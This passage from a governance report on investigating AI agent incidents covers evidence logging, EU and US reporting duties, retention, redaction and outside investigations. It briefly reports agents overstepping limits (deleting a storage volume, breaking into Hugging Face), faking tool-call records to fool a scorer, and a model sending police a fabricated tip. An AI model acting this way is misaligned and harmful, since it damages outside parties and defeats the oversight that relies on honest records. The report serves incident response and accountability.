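If removing all three agents always saves V7, but removing any one of them saves it in only 10% of replays, *ρ* is (1 − 0.3) ÷ 1 = 0.7, and most of the harm depends on the group. If the three agents had worked in sequence, so that removing any one would always save V7, *ρ* would be (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. The measure doesn't distinguish between agents that spread an action among themselves to defeat an investigation and spare agents that the company installed for reliability. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that spare agents could set off false alarms.

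The design then reports cause, responsibility and accountability separately. It uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the agents, and assigns accountability to the people and organisations the agents worked for, according to what they could have foreseen and controlled. If a search finds no cause, the report must state how far the search went, and nobody may treat the result as an exoneration.

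HANSARD is still untested, and Sardianos and colleagues say the largest gap is establishing when a replay is valid. If a hosted model may have changed since the incident, they would not claim causation. They also cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments, which is a good reason not to use *ρ* in disciplinary hearings yet.

The company can use the grading without adopting the rest of the design. In its report on V7, it could write that the agent deleted the volume, citing the logs of two organisations. It could add that the missing instruction contributed, citing 40 replays, and that the runbook error also contributed. It should mark the reason model-x relied on the runbook as unknown, and send that question to the provider with the saved inputs.

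## Retention, access and reporting duties

The company's question about model-x is useful only if the provider still has the model and is willing to answer. The saved inputs may also contain customers' names, which the company may not be allowed to send to the provider. The new AI laws settle only a little of this. They mostly cover certain sensitive uses of AI or a few very large developers, so they usually don't apply to an agent that tidies a company's servers.

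### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The most detailed record-keeping rules in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention the model's context or retrieved documents, so a log could arguably comply without showing whether an instruction was still in the model's context.

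The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. The provider must also keep its technical documentation for ten years. A national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons, and must keep them confidential.

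Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But only certain biometric systems have to log who checked a result. An organisation could therefore follow the oversight rules and still have no copy of what an approver saw.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report it once a causal link with the AI system is reasonably likely, and in any case by these deadlines:

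| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete, which is sensible given how long it takes to establish a cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

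The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the V7 agent were a high-risk system, its provider would have to inform the authorities before experimenting with new summarising software on the only copy. Read literally, the rule restricts investigations and doesn't forbid urgent containment, such as blocking an account. A provider that saves a complete copy first can investigate and contain the incident with little risk.

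Few of these duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were mostly due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. A July summary in The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the Act will leave out many agents. An ordinary server-management agent is not high-risk unless it is, for example, a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Act also exempts military systems and most research and testing before a product's release, the stage at which many of the 2026 incidents happened. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document incidents and report them without undue delay, but it too applies only when the harm is serious.

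The company may have a more pressing duty under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if that law covers it. V7 held orders, which presumably included customers' details, and accidentally losing personal data can count as a breach even if nobody stole it. The company would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A quick restoration from backup might make notification unnecessary, but the company would still have to document the breach.

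### Reporting in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

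Most of the categories apply only when someone is physically injured or a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

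Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have to be reported. Nobody was hurt, but agents faked records of their tool calls to fool a scorer during a test designed to elicit hacking, not deception. A developer could avoid the dispute by reporting the incident anyway.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 summary of the final version. It follows California's definitions closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It exempts universities doing academic research. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the intrusion. If both laws had applied and the intrusion had qualified, its report would have been due by about 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. Neither deadline would have helped during the nine days between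 the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery.

Developers can report only the incidents they notice. Illinois's audit requirement for frontier developers partly addresses this weakness, because an auditor can find that logs are missing before anything goes wrong. But audits follow a schedule, so they are a poor way to warn victims of an incident and work best alongside reporting duties.

These state laws don't cover the company that lost V7, because it uses a model but didn't train one. They also do little to ensure that anyone keeps agent transcripts. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, but it covers the unredacted versions of safety documents that developers publish in redacted form. Congress is considering a narrower duty. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

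### Evidence and reporting in the October practices

The US agencies' October practices are more specific about evidence, but they are voluntary. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists them as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. They are mainly for developers and testers but can also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents.

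According to The National Law Review's summary, an operator should preserve, to the extent an investigation needs them, model weights, intermediate versions from training, test environments, sandbox and network logs, and the actions and tool calls that its controls rejected. Its time-stamped logs should be tamper-resistant and good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family from the one involved should cross-check them.

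Three of the ten practices concern reporting. The operator should:

- notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were only a route to the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders;
- meet its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA;
- share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

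The voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems it compromised, which makes them partly a way for organisations to learn from one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing (a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society) from incident reporting (a formal notification to a designated authority). Information about a near-miss can be useful to other developers even if no law requires anyone to report it.

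A TechRadar contributor from Mitiga points out that the practices tell operators to monitor the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not identity. A deployed agent uses tokens and service accounts to act on other systems, and identity logs are among the few records that the agent doesn't write. An organisation that adopts the practices should also monitor identity logs.

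A law firm writing in the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. Regulators already ask similar questions. Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue told Help Net Security that a regulator is unlikely to conclude that an organisation was just unlucky. The regulator will ask whether the organisation took measures appropriate to the risk, and the organisation needs evidence to answer.

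### Slow disclosure and short-lived logs

An outside victim often can't start looking for evidence until the agent's operator contacts them or publishes an account. Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents as of 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

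The true median is probably longer, because the ledger is missing slow disclosures of recent incidents and incidents that nobody has disclosed at all. For example, an incident that began on 1 September could be in the ledger by 30 October only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days. Some victims hear privately before the public does, though.

Even the number of incidents depends heavily on who counts them. The TechRadar contributor found about 30 accounts disclosed by four developers between July and October, but he puts the likely number above 80 by his own tally. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 by May, including faked results that harmed no outsider. Two of these counts come from security vendors, and all three use different definitions.

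Potential victims can use these delays to help decide how long to keep their logs. TechRadar gives two examples besides the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia about the Medicare portal. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. Logs kept for 30 days would have expired in all three cases, and logs kept for 90 days would have left Australia's investigators less than a week to copy them.

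Keeping logs for six months would have been enough each time. The baseline for US federal agencies requires them to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes the design that CISA released in August to help agencies meet this baseline.

Disclosures often lack the details that another investigator would need. Manifold found the exact model and version for only about seven of its 59 incidents (12%), and a full account of the root cause for about 14 (24%). Without the version, an organisation that uses the same product can't tell whether its own agent is affected. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, a software company, suggests using the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as a rough template. Eurasia Review argues for structured reports of incidents and near-misses that state the agent's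 assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what effects followed. Adding the model version and the period that outsiders should check in their logs would also be useful.

### Reasons to keep less

A complete record of an agent's inputs may be the most sensitive collection of files a company has. If the operations agent read part of the orders database while looking for unused volumes, its context would contain customers' names and addresses, and so would every saved copy. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Investigating possible incidents is a legitimate purpose, but it can't justify keeping everything indefinitely.

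Confidentiality agreements cause a similar problem, because a client that lets a software firm work on its code may not have agreed to let the firm's model provider or an investigator read it. The records are also attractive to thieves, because transcripts can contain passwords and, after a hacking test, working attack tools. CISA's design treats the logging system as critical to security, since an intruder there could corrupt the evidence or prevent the people watching for attacks from seeing them.

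Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, can limit what an organisation has to disclose. The October practices call for after-action reports but don't address privilege. The National Law Review advises organising investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. In the United States, privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company can't withhold its storage log by sending it to a lawyer. Privilege may not protect an investigator's report either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

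Privilege can also make the investigation worse. Engineers can't repair a fault described only in a memo they aren't allowed to read, and giving the memo to outsiders may end its protection. The company would do better to write a plain factual report for everyone who has to act on it, and put its lawyers' assessment of liability in a separate document.

### Partial remedies

CISA recommends deciding separately which logs must be searchable at once, which can move to cheaper storage, and which need protection as evidence. It also warns against making a security analytics platform the only permanent store, because processing on arrival can strip out detail. The company could combine this with tighter access to sensitive text:

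| Store | Contents | Kept for | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Identifiers, tool names, authorisation decisions and hashes | One year, searchable for the first six months | Operations and security staff |
| Restricted | Full model inputs, retrieved text, tool arguments and approval screens | Six months | Named investigators, for a stated reason |
| Evidence | Write-once copies of everything under an incident hold | Until the investigation and any legal claims end | The investigators and their lawyers |

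Records from agents that only read public documents might need to stay in the restricted store for 30 days. The default period can be fairly short because an incident hold suspends deletion for selected records, but a hold can't recover records deleted before anyone noticed the incident. The hold should cover more than the incident first appears to involve. For example, OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of the relevant activity. For V7, the company should hold the records of every run by all three agents since the runbook's last correct revision, then lift the hold on those that prove irrelevant.

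Redaction lets the company share a record without sharing everything in it. The difficulty is that removing even one name changes the record's hash, so the recipient can't tell an honest redaction from tampering. The company can avoid this by splitting each record into pieces when the software writes it. For each piece of text *t*ᵢ, the software generates a long random number *s*ᵢ and computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ),

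where H is the hash function. It then computes one hash for the whole record,

*R* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ),

and has an outside service timestamp it. To redact the second piece, the company hands over *h*₂ instead of *s*₂ and *t*₂. The recipient computes the other hashes from the text, combines them with *h*₂ and checks that the result is *R*.

The random numbers are necessary because a short text is easy to guess from its hash. Without them, someone who suspected that a redacted piece was the name of one of 50,000 customers could hash all 50,000 names in seconds and look for a match. When the company has to erase a name permanently, it should delete the random number along with the text.

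This method proves that the company hasn't altered the visible text, but not that the hidden text was irrelevant. The company should therefore give a reason for each redaction and let someone both sides trust read the original. It should also log every time somebody opens a restricted record, with the person's name and reason, and have a manager outside the investigation review the log. Logging access won't stop employees from misusing records they are allowed to read, but it makes misuse easier to discover.

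### Evidence split among three companies

Often no single company has the evidence for an incident. With a typical agent it is divided as follows:

| Company | Evidence it usually has | Evidence it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its exact version, training data, safety-filter decisions and any reasoning hidden from customers | What the tools did, and who approved it |
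| Deployer | Instructions, identities, approvals and its own systems' logs | The model's internals and the tool vendor's logs |
| Tool vendor | Requests received, authorisation decisions and the resulting changes | The conversation, and the reason for the request |

If a vendor runs the whole agent as a service, the deployer may not have the transcript. TechRadar advises deployers in this position to rely on the audit logs of their own identity, cloud and data systems, and to treat the agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim.

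When record-keeping is split between companies, records can be missing if each company assumes that another is keeping them. Some customers, for good privacy reasons, ask their model provider not to store prompts or responses. The deployer then has the only copy. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how its guidance on information sharing could cover technical evidence from AI incidents.

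Article 25 of the AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems. Providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, though most free, open-source tools are exempt. Other deployers have to negotiate. For the operations agent, the company should ask its model provider and storage provider for these terms:

- Notice of any incident affecting the company within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, sent to a named security contact. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to a public mailbox.
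- Preservation of named records within hours of a request, before anyone has agreed who was at fault.
- The exact model version for each response, and access to that version for replays for at least six months.
- Logs in a usable format, with the company's own trace identifiers.
- Answers to technical questions from staff who know the system.
- Permission to share the evidence with regulators, affected parties and outside investigators, under confidentiality where necessary.
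- The same duties for resellers and subcontractors.

The company should test the preservation clause in a drill, because a vendor may have agreed to supply a log that it doesn't keep. The company should also read the indemnity clause, which determines who pays. If that clause makes the vendor liable as soon as it admits an error, the vendor's lawyers will probably discourage its engineers from answering questions.

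A small customer may be unable to change a large provider's standard contract, but it can still save its own inputs and tool calls and choose vendors partly by the logs they offer. For a tool that can delete data, being able to export logs and recover recently deleted items may be more useful than a provider's promise to cooperate.

### Terms for outside investigators

Wijk and colleagues describe the terms of their investigation at OpenAI. They agreed with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI set the period they could examine. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to fill gaps in their data.

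The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe what it had removed. OpenAI allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the models' reasoning, down from over 100 in the researchers' private report. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions, except where the text notes them.

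Those terms are narrower than what METR would want for an investigation of root causes:

| | At OpenAI | For root-cause work |
|---|---|---|
| Models | No access to the main model | Ability to run every model involved |
| Agent data | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, with more on request | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate the incident |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Interviews with staff |
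| Training | Outside the scope | Searches of the training data and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of it |
| Safeguards and planned repairs | Outside the scope | An assessment of whether the repairs address the cause |

The redaction rights probably did less damage than the limits on scope. The researchers read unredacted transcripts and stand by their conclusions, which gives readers some protection against misleading omissions. But nobody can check a conclusion about training that the investigators weren't allowed to examine.

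Voluntary access also affects what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't need another invitation, which is a strong reason to make some investigations mandatory. A public investigator could also demand records from several companies at once, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face each worked for days without knowing that the other had the evidence it was missing.

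The objections to such duties are mostly practical. Few people have the skills to investigate incidents, and many of them work for the developers or depend on their cooperation. A months-long official inquiry might delay repairs. A government office with transcripts from every major developer would be a valuable target for spies. Companies that fear lawsuits might also write less down or define incidents more narrowly. OpenAI's voluntary cooperation was fairly generous, and a badly designed duty could reduce such cooperation to the legal minimum.

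US aviation law partly addresses the fear of lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence and uses manufacturers' experts. Its accident reports can't be used in civil suits for damages, though victims can still sue using the underlying facts. A similar body for AI could start with incidents in which a developer's agents break into outside systems or cause serious harm, and leave cases like V7 to the companies involved.

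Such a body would need the power to order the preservation of evidence on the first day, before the inquiry's scope is settled. METR suggests that a narrower initial investigation could establish the basic facts for the public while the longer work continues. The investigator should also be able to require tests of a withdrawn model inside the developer's own secure systems. OpenAI had good reason to deactivate and encrypt the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but a developer can keep a model safely out of use and still let investigators test it.
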